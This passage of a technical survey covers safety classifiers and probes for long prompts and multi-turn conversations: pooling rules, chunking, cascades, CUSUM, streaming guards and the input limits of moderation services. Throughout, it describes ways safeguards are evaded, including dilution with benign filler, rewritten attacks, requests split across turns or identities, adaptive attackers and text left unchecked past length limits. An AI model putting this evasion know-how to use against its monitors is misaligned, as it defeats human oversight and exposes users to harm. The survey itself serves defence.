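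Another option is to use only the last token's activations and rely on the protected model to gather the evidence there. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared this with explicit pooling in 20 domains, on texts of up to 512 tokens. The average AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Averaging over only the response raised the mean's AUROC to 0.932, so the prompt may have acted as filler in these texts. But the last token consistently did poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, so this choice also needs testing on each new task.

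### A softmax that gives filler almost no weight

A softmax can behave almost like a maximum if the harmful tokens score far enough above the rest. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used this property to repair a probe that averaged its token scores. In their tests, they added benign sentences after harmful prompts. The original probe still worked with two added sentences, but flagged 81% of the prompts with four, 30% with six and 6% with eight. At eight sentences, 90% of the attacks succeeded.

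The first fix was to change the threshold to −18. Benign prompts scored around −24 and diluted attacks never scored below about −4, so the new threshold caught every attack, even with 256 added sentences. At that length, the average had levelled off near zero, which the researchers identify as the filler's average score.

If that is right, the probe would also wrongly flag a message made only of those harmless sentences, because their average score of about zero is far above the new threshold of −18. The researchers chose that threshold to flag 1% of their benign prompts, but those prompts evidently scored much lower than the filler did. The filler may have scored higher because it followed a harmful request, which would have affected its activations. Scoring the filler alone would show whether this is the reason.

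Their second repair, a harm-weighted pool, is a softmax-weighted mean of the tokens' harm scores. A token with score s_j gets a weight proportional to e^(τs_j), where τ is a constant.

The pooled score stayed at 57, above the threshold of 6, even after 256 sentences of padding. Bosco and Srinivasan call the rule "dilution-invariant by construction" and say that neither the amount nor the content of the padding affects the score.

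That claim is too strong, because softmax weighting delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. The amount of filler needed to dilute this probe's output depends on τ and the gap between harmful and filler scores. If harmful tokens score 57, filler scores 0 and τ is 1, each harmful token weighs as much as about 6 × 10²⁴ filler tokens, more than any real text could contain. If τ is 0.1, each weighs as much as only about 300, so ten harmful tokens would lose half their weight after about 3,000 tokens of filler. The flat result at 256 sentences shows that this probe had a wide enough gap for this filler, but another probe with the same formula might not.

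The test also favoured the rule because the filler always came after the harmful text, where it could not change the harmful tokens' scores. A fuller test would vary the filler's position, as the Gemini experiment did. It would also include long benign texts, because a softmax this sharp is nearly as prone to false alarms as a maximum.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

In a cascade, a probe decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model with written instructions decides the cases in between.

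Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The error estimates overlap widely, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

If a mean probe in the first stage of a cascade gives a diluted attack the same low score as ordinary code, the attack passes without reaching the language model in the second stage. That model can also miss harmful passages in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4% of them and 11.4% of the short ones. Operators therefore have to test each stage and the whole system on long inputs.

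McKenzie and colleagues chose uncertain cases differently. They sent a fixed percentage of texts, those with scores closest to the median, to the second classifier and then averaged the two classifiers' scores. Combining a probe with a weaker language model could outperform either one alone, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. But half of the test texts were high-stakes, so the median score lay between the two classes. In ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the texts near the median would be typical harmless ones, and the system would waste its second check on them.

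Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's two-stage system also needs 40 times less computation than running their exchange classifier on everything. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the new safeguards require about 1% more computation than having no safeguards, compared with 23.7% more for the previous generation.

### Attacks that change the request itself

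Better pooling helps only if some part of the text scores high. Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks to disguise them, then kept only the rewrites that still drew harmful answers. The selected rolling-mean probe missed 42.5% of these, the original attention probe missed 43.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

Two rules missed far fewer of the rewritten attacks: 14.2% for the moving average and 3.9% for MultiMax after attention training. But probes using these rules also flagged 75% and 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, rates that few operators would accept. The researchers conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the safeguard.

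Alfano and colleagues report a more encouraging result from replaying attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Adding their probe cut the share of all attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one successful attack still went undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The automated attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could learn from the probe's decisions might do better.

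## Splitting a text into chunks and taking the worst score

An operator who can't change a classifier's pooling rule can split a long text into chunks, have the classifier score each one separately and keep the highest score. An ordinary guard model or moderation service then behaves as if it used maximum pooling. Operators often have to split long texts anyway, because many classifiers limit the length of their input.

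### Text beyond the input limit

When a text exceeds a classifier's length limit, the software may return an error, report an incomplete check, or drop the excess without warning. The last is the most dangerous. Johnnyagah's *Prompt Injection Guardrail* includes sample code that cuts the input at 512 tokens before scoring it, and the caller gets no sign that the classifier didn't process the rest.

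*Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives the same window of 512 tokens, or about 380 words, for Meta's prompt injection detector. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The housing association's 4,000-word minutes would need about ten segments.

Microsoft's limits are larger. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the service that scores text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm accepts 10,000 characters at a time by default, and customers should split longer texts. Prompt Shields accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters, plus up to five documents totaling no more than another 10,000. According to an older page, *Prompt Shields*, longer inputs cause an error.

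Other software can do the splitting. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway, AISIX, that sends Microsoft's service at most 10,000 characters per call, splitting longer texts into chunks and checking every chunk. The calls run one after another, so a 200,000-character document takes about 20 times as long to check as one that fits in a single call.

Splitting a text to fit a service's input limit doesn't necessarily prevent dilution. A chunk of 10,000 characters contains roughly 1,650 words, so a 40-word request makes up only 2.4% of it. In tests by Chen and colleagues, guard models already performed much worse on texts of 1,024 words than on texts of 256. The best chunk size may therefore be far below the input limit.

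Google has quickly raised the token limit for the prompt injection filter in Model Armor, its screening service. The limit was 2,000 tokens in mid-2025, when Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that detection became less accurate beyond the limit and that the service returned no error. Google Cloud listed a limit of 10,000 tokens by August 2026 and 65,536 by November.

If a filter finds nothing in a text that exceeds its limit, Google Cloud now returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". An application that blocks only when the filter reports a match would still let the text through, so the developer has to treat a skipped check as unfinished.

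Amazon limits how fast customers can run text through its content filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* lists a default allowance of 200 text units per second in some US regions and 25 in most others, with each unit being 1,000 characters. A text of 32,768 words has about 200,000 characters, so at the lower rate it would use up a customer's whole allowance for eight seconds. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) shows that each response can include the number of characters checked and the total submitted, which a caller can compare to see whether any text went unchecked.

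Neither OpenAI's moderation guide nor its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a maximum length for text or advice on splitting it. OpenAI does limit how many tokens a customer can submit to *omni-moderation* per minute, from 10,000 on the lowest tiers to 500,000 on the highest. A text of 32,768 words has about 44,000 tokens, more than many small customers can submit in a minute. These limits don't show how well the model detects a short harmful passage in a long text, so operators have to test that themselves.

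### The algorithm

Chunked detection has four steps:

1. Choose a chunk length W and a step S, the distance between the start of one chunk and the start of the next. If S equals W, the chunks don't overlap.
2. Cut the text into chunks that start at the first word and then every S words, until they cover the whole text.
3. Give each chunk to the classifier as a separate text, without the other chunks.
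4. Flag the whole text if the classifier flags any chunk. This is the same as comparing the highest chunk score with the threshold.

The system also needs a rule for chunks for which the classifier returns an error or no usable label. If the system treats them as safe, part of the text goes unchecked, just as it would after truncation.

Without overlap, a boundary may cut a harmful passage in two. If a passage of L words starts at a random place and is no longer than a chunk, the chance of a cut is

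(L − 1)/W

A 50-word passage and 256-word chunks give a chance of about 19%. In the worst case, each chunk contains only half of the passage.

Overlap removes this risk for short passages. Any passage of up to W − S + 1 words falls entirely within at least one chunk. For chunks of 256 words that start every 128 words, the limit is 129 words. This overlap nearly doubles the number of chunks, from 128 to 255 for a text of 32,768 words.

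AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* includes a program that checks generated code in this way before saving it. The program splits each file into 1,000-character chunks without overlap and refuses to save the file if the service flags any chunk. By the formula above, a 300-character passage has about a 30% chance of crossing a boundary. The cuts can also split a word or a line of code, which a program could avoid by cutting at the nearest line break.

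### Choosing the chunk size

A harmful request makes up a larger share of a smaller chunk. If the 40-word request in the minutes falls within a single chunk, it makes up 8% of a 512-word chunk, 16% of a 256-word chunk and 63% of a 64-word chunk.

Splitting a text removes context the classifier could use, such as the sentence showing that a threat in a news report is a quotation. Smaller chunks also mean more scores for each text, and so more chances of a false alarm.

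Small chunks also cost more. A guard model needs its instructions with every chunk, so it may process more instructions than text. AWS notes that its service charges the same for a 600-character chunk as for a 1,000-character one. Splitting a text into 250-character chunks instead of 1,000-character ones would therefore quadruple the bill.

### What chunking gained in LongGuard

Chen and colleagues tested chunked detection on six of their guard models, using non-overlapping chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words. They measured the results by the F1 score for harmful text. This combines recall with precision, the percentage of flagged texts that really are harmful:

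F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. The table gives the average over the six guards.

| Length of text | Whole text | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| 1,024 words | 73.8 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 77.8 |
| 4,096 words | 59.8 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
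| 16,384 words | 49.2 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.7 |
| 32,768 words | 40.2 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.5 |

At the full length, 256-word chunks raised the score from 40 to 78, close to the guards' performance on short texts. The best single setting for sharpening the guards' attention reached only 56. Chunking also works without access to a model's weights, so customers of an online service can use it.

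On the shortest texts, scoring the whole text was about a point better. Splitting probably didn't cause this difference, because a chunk size of 256 or 512 words leaves a 256-word text in one piece. Some other detail of the procedure, such as how missing labels were handled, may be responsible.

The different chunk sizes have similar F1 scores but very different false alarm rates, as the next table shows for the longest texts. The recall figures for chunked detection are estimates calculated from the average F1 scores and false alarm rates.

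| Method at 32,768 words | Number of chunks | F1 | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 1 | 40.2 | 29% | 16% |
| 512-word chunks | 64 | 77.5 | about 79% | 35% |
| 256-word chunks | 128 | 78.1 | about 85% | 45% |
| 128-word chunks | 256 | 77.4 | about 90% | 58% |
| 64-word chunks | 512 | 76.1 | about 95% | 75% |
| Flagging every text | – | 73.3 | 100% | 100% |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. About 58% of the benchmark's texts are harmful, so a system that flagged everything would have a precision of 58% and an F1 score of 73.3. The best chunk size raised the F1 score by only five points over that. In ordinary traffic, where harmful texts are rare, a classifier that flags 45% of long harmless texts would be unusable.

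Chunking still helped the guards tell harmful texts from safe ones. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these rates imply that the average harmful text scored about 0.4 standard deviations above the average safe one when the guards scored whole texts, and about 1.2 above with 512-word chunks, the best chunk size by this measure. The gap was about 1.8 on 256-word texts, so chunking recovered roughly half of the lost separation. The estimate is rough because it treats six different guards as one.

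### Choosing settings by length

Chen and colleagues' full chunking system follows the same procedure as their attention-sharpening system. If a first pass over the whole text doesn't flag it, the system looks up a chunk size for the text's length and type (prompt or response). The options include no chunking. Chen and colleagues chose the sizes using 70% of the LongGuard benchmark and tested them on the rest.

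On the test portion, which covers all eight lengths, the average F1 score rose from 64.9 to 82.0, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. The guards processed 1.4 times as many tokens as before on 256-word texts and 2.9 times as many on the longest texts. These counts include the first pass over the whole text, and they probably overstate the extra computation, because attention takes more work per token in a long text than in a short chunk. The system can score chunks in parallel to reduce the delay.

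Most of this complexity added little. The average score across five benchmarks was 61.8 for the original guards, 82.2 with one fixed chunk size per guard and 83.6 with the full system. Adding the first pass over the whole text to a system that already chose settings by length and type raised the score by only 0.1 points. An operator with a tight budget could skip that pass and keep nearly all of the measured gain.

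The benefit depended on the guard:

| Guard model | Average over five benchmarks: gain from chunking |
|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 40.0 points |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 40.0 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.4 points |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 22.7 points |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 1.8 points |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 points |

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard already had high scores on these benchmarks, so chunking could improve them only slightly. An average gain can also come mostly from one benchmark. For YuFeng-XGuard, many-shot jailbreaks accounted for nearly 18 of the 22.7 points. Recall on that benchmark rose from 11% to 100%, mostly because chunking fixed the missing labels. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was about 6 points.

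With chunking, all six guards caught every many-shot jailbreak. This is a poor test of dilution, because nearly every chunk of such a prompt contains something the classifier can detect. The benchmark also contains no safe texts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored just as well.

Chunking also helped with other kinds of filler. The average F1 score rose from 47 to 71 for chatbot conversation, from 57 to 74 for Chinese Wikipedia text and from 68 to 80 for computer code. The gain was largest for conversation, where the guards had missed the most without chunking.

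### Why false alarms grow with the number of chunks

With 512-word chunks, the average false alarm rate was 14.2% for texts that fitted in one chunk and 34.9% for texts of 64 chunks. If every chunk had an independent 14.2% chance of a false alarm, the rate for 64 chunks would be

1 − (1 − 0.142)^64 ≈ 99.99%

The observed rate is much lower because most chunks contain only encyclopedia text, which is much less likely to cause a false alarm than the embedded passage.

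A better model gives the embedded passage a 14.2% chance of triggering a false alarm and every other chunk a smaller chance q. For 64 chunks, this gives

1 − (1 − 0.142)(1 − q)^63 = 0.349

so q is about 0.44%. The table compares both models with the observed rates.

| Chunks in the text | Observed false alarms | All chunks alike and independent | One embedded passage, 0.44% per filler chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
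| 1 | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 26.4% | 14.6% |
| 8 | 22.2% | 70.7% | 16.8% |
| 32 | 29.7% | 99.3% | 25.1% |
| 64 | 34.9% | almost 100% | 34.9% |

The second model fits the first and last rows by construction, but its predictions are too low in between. Actual false alarms rose quickly at first and then more slowly. This would happen if some guards or some subjects caused most of the errors. Texts prone to false alarms would trigger one within a few chunks, and the others would trigger none even as they grew longer.

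Even a false-alarm rate of 0.44% per chunk is too high for long documents. A text made of 64 chunks of filler, with no embedded passage, would have about a 25% chance of being flagged. Smaller chunks make this worse. The same calculation for 64-word chunks gives a rate of about 0.23% per filler chunk, but it takes eight of them to cover as much text as one 512-word chunk. Together, those eight cause a false alarm about 1.8% of the time.

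Guards may make more errors on ordinary documents, because guards from the same list of models as those tested had already screened the filler. Some errors remained even after this screening, perhaps because the chunks joined pieces that the guards had screened separately. An operator's users will paste in crime reports, medical leaflets and novels that nobody has screened.

### Stricter thresholds for longer texts

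An operator can keep the false alarm rate steady by raising the threshold as the number of chunks grows. If a text has N independent chunks and the operator accepts a total false alarm rate of α, each chunk may have a rate of

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) ≈ α/N

For a total of 1% over 64 chunks, this is about 0.016% per chunk, 28 times lower than the 0.44% estimated for the filler. For a total of 0.1%, it is about 0.0016%.

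Rates this low are hard to measure one chunk at a time. At 0.016%, an operator would need about 64,000 benign chunks to observe ten false alarms. The formula is also stricter than necessary when false alarms cluster in the same documents, as they appear to do in LongGuard.

Calibrating on whole documents avoids both problems. The operator sorts real benign documents into bands by length, finds the highest chunk score in each document, and sets each band's threshold so that only 1% of its documents score above it. With 5,000 documents in a band, about 50 would score above the threshold, which is enough to estimate it reasonably well. At a target of 0.1%, only about five would, so the operator would need more documents.

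A higher threshold for longer texts gives some of the advantage back to an attacker, who can add filler to move a text into a band where the threshold is higher. But the threshold rises slowly with the number of chunks. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, going from one chunk to 64 lowered recall from 95% to 65%, a much smaller drop than averaging caused.

This method requires numerical scores, which not every service provides. Amazon's ApplyGuardrail reports its content filter's confidence only as none, low, medium or high, so an operator can't raise the threshold by a small amount. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a newer service that returns numerical scores for severity and confidence and lets customers set their own thresholds. OpenAI's moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category,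 but OpenAI warns that the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model.

### A second opinion on flagged chunks

Another option is to send only the flagged chunks to a slower, more accurate classifier, as in the cascades used with activation probes. At a flag rate of 0.44% per chunk, the second classifier would process about one filler chunk in 230.

If a second classifier cleared 95% of the false flags and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, the false alarm rate for a text of 64 filler chunks would fall from about 25% to 1.4%. If it also confirmed 95% of the harmful chunks, overall recall would fall from 79% to 75%. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

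The second classifier can also receive the text around a flagged chunk, which can help it recognize when a threat is a quotation. The system should identify the flagged chunk and ask the classifier to assess it specifically. If the system resubmits the whole document without identifying the chunk, the filler may dilute the evidence again.

Heimann and colleagues' test of two Claude models on contracts shows that adding a second model's check can work. But the larger model rechecked whole contracts, so the test doesn't show how much surrounding text to include.

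### Using more than the highest score

An operator can also use top-k pooling, which averages the k highest chunk scores, as He and colleagues did with the eight highest-scoring windows of their probe. But harmful content often fits in a single chunk. If one chunk scores 0.95 and the next two highest score 0.1 each, the top-three average is 0.38, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

Overlapping the chunks reduces this loss. When each chunk starts halfway through the previous one, a harmful passage usually raises the scores of two chunks, though one of them may contain only part of it.

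Noisy-or pooling, the rule from the multiple instance defence for email, calculates the probability that at least one part is harmful. Several moderately suspicious chunks can trigger a flag together, but small errors also add up. If each of 64 harmless chunks scores 0.02, the combined score is 0.73, whereas taking the highest score would give 0.02. Noisy-or pooling therefore needs chunk scores that are accurate probabilities even near zero, or a threshold that depends on length.

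### Classifiers that score text as it arrives

A streaming classifier checks a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. When an application streams an answer and requests OpenAI's moderation scores with it, however, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete. Google's Model Armor has a real-time mode that checks streamed text with no token limit.

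Amazon's service checks streamed output every 50 characters by default. AWS recommends an interval of 1,000 characters for long outputs such as computer code, which reduces the checks on a 5,000-character function from 100 to 5. The interval determines how often the service checks the output, but dilution depends on how much earlier text each check includes.

Other classifiers give a verdict at every token. Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of Qwen3Guard, by attaching two small classification heads to a language model's final layer. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, the model classifies the user's prompt as a whole, then labels each token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe.

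If a system flags an answer as soon as one token is labelled unsafe, it is in effect using maximum pooling with chunks of a single token. Adding filler should then never reduce recall, provided the token scores stay the same. But Qwen3Guard-Stream lost even more recall than the standard version in LongGuard:

| Model, in strict mode | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 16,384 words | At 32,768 words |
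|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 85% | 69% | 28% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 88% | 80% | 63% | 33% |

The likely reason is that each verdict depends on the text before it. The classification heads use the output of the model's final layer, where attention has already combined information from the harmful passage and the filler. The filler may therefore have lowered the highest score before the maximum applies.

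The false alarm rate supports this explanation. It fell from 21.5% at 256 words to 4.8% at 32,768. If the token scores had stayed the same, taking the maximum over more tokens would have caused more false alarms on long texts.

These figures cover both answers and prompts, and the model judges each prompt as a whole. Chen and colleagues list Qwen3Guard-Stream among the guards whose losses differed most between prompts and answers, so its recall on answers alone may have fallen by a different amount.

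An operator could limit the influence of earlier filler by restarting a streaming classifier every few hundred words and giving it the user's question and a short overlap from the previous chunk. The classifier would then score each part of a long answer in a short context, as in ordinary chunked detection. Chen and colleagues tested chunking only on guards that judge a complete text, so the gain could differ for a streaming classifier. A long prompt would also need to be split, because repeating all of it at every restart would reintroduce any filler it contains.

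## Harm that no single chunk contains

Taking the highest chunk score can detect a harmful text only if at least one chunk looks harmful to the classifier on its own. A request for weapon instructions hidden in meeting minutes meets this condition. The multiple instance rule gives the wrong answer for harmful texts whose chunks are each harmless on their own.

Sometimes a document's meaning depends on passages that are far apart. Suppose the minutes record on page one that a single flat is behind on its fees, on page three that the flat is on the ground floor, and on page six that Mr Okafor is the only ground-floor resident. A reader can identify the debtor only by combining all three pages.

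Over a conversation, requests that are each allowed can also add up to something forbidden. A teacher might let pupils ask a chatbot about single sentences but forbid it to write their essays. A pupil who asks for an opening line, then an argument, then an example and so on ends up with an essay without ever requesting one. Weak signals can add up too, as when forty gushing sentences in a restaurant review suggest that the owner wrote it, though any one of them would be little evidence of that.

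Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, formally define this failure as a harmful conversation in which every turn scores below the single-turn threshold, but a score that also accounts for earlier turns would exceed its own threshold. They note a parallel in privacy research, where harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which a series of innocent-looking pictures tells a hateful story. A monitor that assessed all of the user's prompts so far had high recall and very few false alarms. Some attackers split up content so that no part looks harmful.

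### Weak signals in every chunk

In the earlier example, one of the 64 chunks was harmful and scored 4 standard deviations above the benign average. Suppose instead that all 64 chunks score 0.5 standard deviations above it, with the same 1% limit on false alarms for the whole text.

Averaging 64 independent scores reduces their random variation to 0.125 standard deviations but leaves the shared shift of 0.5 unchanged. With a threshold of 0.29, the mean catches about 95% of these texts. The maximum has a threshold of 3.60, which each raised chunk has only about a 0.1% chance of exceeding, so with 64 chunks it catches about 6% of the texts. The shared shift would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations for the maximum to catch 95%.

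Replacing the mean with the maximum therefore stops padding from diluting a harmful chunk's score, but it can let through harm spread across chunks that the mean would have caught. Using both rules keeps false alarms low in this example. If each rule wrongly flags at most 0.5% of benign texts, together they wrongly flag at most 1%.

| Signal in a text of 64 chunks | Caught by the maximum | Caught by the mean | Caught by at least one, at 0.5% each |
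|---|---|---|---|
| One chunk raised by 4 | 65% | 3% | about 59% |
| Every chunk raised by 0.5 | 6% | 95% | about 92% |

The mean works less well on real documents, because their chunks resemble each other. If every pair of chunks had a correlation of 0.1, the mean would catch only about 20% of the cases where harm is spread evenly, and adding more chunks would hardly help.

### Larger windows and whole-text scores

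No pooling rule can find Mr Okafor's debt from chunk scores if every chunk gets an ordinary score. The classifier has to process the relevant passages together.

Overlapping chunks capture two passages together only if the passages are close to each other. With 256-word chunks that start every 128 words, two passages are certain to share a chunk only if they and the text between them total at most 129 words. Larger chunks can contain passages that are farther apart, but they can also contain more filler.

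A multi-scale system scores the same text in windows of several lengths. For a text of 32,768 words, windows of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 32,768 words give 169 scores, compared with 128 for the shortest windows alone. The 41 extra scores add few chances for a false alarm, but the classifier has to process the text four times, or nearly seven times if the shorter windows overlap by half. Each length also needs its own threshold, as in the scan statistics of Chan and Walther.

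Only the longest window is certain to contain all the relevant passages, but guard models do worst at that length. On LongGuard, their average recall at 32,768 words was about 23%, even though each harmful text contained a complete harmful passage. Because the passages were complete, the benchmark contained almost nothing that only a whole-text pass could find. This explains why adding such a pass to the chunking system of Chen and colleagues raised its score by only 0.1 points, and why that result is a poor reason to leave the pass out.

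### Adding up evidence over a conversation

In a conversation, each message is a natural chunk. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging message scores fails when the threshold is fixed. If every message scores 0.5, the average is still 0.5 after four messages or twenty, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. The mean did well in the 64-chunk example only because its threshold fell with length, from 2.33 for one chunk to 0.29 for 64.

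Corll's alternative starts with the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that contain suspicious phrasing, plus bonuses for signs such as steadily rising scores. Four suspicious messages that each score 0.5 therefore get a combined score of 0.95. The rule caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 benign conversations. Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from sentences in known adversarial prompts, so the test favors a system that searches for typical phrases.

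Harmless messages can dilute the share of suspicious ones, as they did at the start of 15 of the 54 missed attacks. Recall was zero on two other datasets, where the attacks used innocuous language throughout and no message raised the score.

A standard way to accumulate weak evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. Let x_t be the score of message t and k an allowance for normal variation. Starting from S₀ = 0, the system computes

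S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. Here is a short run with k = 0.3 and h = 1:

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x_t | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| CUSUM S_t | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The alarm comes at message 7, although a threshold of 0.7 on single messages would have let all seven through.

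The reset at zero protects against filler at the start. After a hundred harmless messages that score 0.1 each, S is still zero. Without the reset, it would have fallen to −20, which could hide whatever followed. Harmless messages between suspicious ones still lower S, by 0.2 each in this example.

The highest value S reaches equals the largest total excess over k in any unbroken run of messages. CUSUM therefore scans windows of every length while storing only one number. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the same method to the tokens within a single prompt, to find a sustained rise in how unpredictable they are.

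A higher h causes fewer false alarms but delays real ones. The standard formulas for this trade-off often assume independent scores. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests modelling each score as dependent on the past instead, which suits a conversation better.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM, a cumulative sum, to predict when a series of manipulative messages is about to make a chatbot comply. It computes a risk score from a language model's activations at each turn, accumulates the scores, and simulates possible next turns when the sum is near the threshold. On the main dataset, it caught 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the chatbot complied, with a 7.9% false alarm rate. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% of attacks, and caught them earlier, but the false alarm rate rose to 13.8%.

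Even 7.9% is about eighty times the rate that operators of large chatbots aim for, and it might be higher in long conversations. Yan and colleagues set k to the average benign score, so harmless messages raise the sum about as much as they lower it. With the reset at zero, the sum then tends to grow with the square root of the number of messages. Their main test conversations averaged about five turns, too few to show the problem. A larger k would pull the sum back towards zero in benign conversations, but the system would then ignore the weakest signals.

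### Monitors that process the whole history

If each message looks ordinary, a monitor has to consider the messages together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring on 583 benign tasks and 582 harmful ones that a user had split into innocuous-looking requests to an AI agent. The table gives results for one language model, Gemma 4 26B, with different inputs and instructions. The thresholds allowed false alarms on up to 10% of benign conversations. A flag counts as well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task.

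| What the monitor assesses | Recall | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model call picks out of the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The 78% in the first row means that most of these tasks contained a step that looked suspicious by itself once the agent acted on it. Adding the conversation history raised recall to 96%, but nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, so real conversations may differ.

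Monitoring a conversation takes much more computation if the monitor reprocesses the whole history at every message. For 100 messages of 100 words each, it would process 505,000 words instead of 10,000. Storing and reusing earlier computations avoids much of this repeated work. Picking out quotations takes two model calls per message.

Whether a conversation becomes harmful also depends on the chatbot's answers, since the same questions may get vague or detailed replies. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained TurnGate, a monitor that assesses each reply together with the conversation so far before the user receives it. They compared it with other monitors on dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. The benign and harmful dialogues used similar technical vocabulary, which makes false alarms more likely than in ordinary traffic.

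| Monitor | Harmful dialogues missed | Benign dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, given a summary | 99.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, given a summary | 81.5% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.2, given only the user's messages | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 16.6% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard received the history and the new reply, so missing text doesn't explain their failures. They have learned to recognise harmful content, which is a different task from judging whether harmless-looking pieces add up to something dangerous. Summaries from a small language model hardly helped. They shorten the input but can drop important details, and the guard still has to judge how the pieces fit together. The quotations worked much better in the experiment by Pramod and colleagues, but that experiment used different test conversations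 and a monitor with instructions written for the task.

TurnGate blocked 41% of harmful dialogues at the right turn and another 41% too early. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of the harmful cybersecurity dialogues, compared with 21% for one trained on cybersecurity. An automated attacker that adapted to TurnGate's decisions had a success rate of 26% after one round of attempts and nearly 68% after five.

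Results for the same guard can vary widely between datasets. Mishra and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.997 for a small version of Qwen3Guard on 972 conversations, most of them gradually escalating attacks. They also found that every harmful conversation in an existing test set had three user turns and every benign one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would have got a perfect score.

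Users can also spread requests over many conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) proposes keeping a buffer of each user's most suspicious past prompts, so that harmless ones don't crowd them out. This requires storing prompts for longer, and it works only if the operator can link the requests to the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) analyses this limit in detail.

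### Classifiers that combine prompt and response

A chatbot's answer can be as ambiguous as an isolated chunk. "Use the second one, at half strength" might refer to a paint or a fertiliser, and a reader can't tell which without the question. Anthropic's older safeguards used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which assesses the answer together with the prompt, and then built versions that use less compute.

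| System | Computation, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

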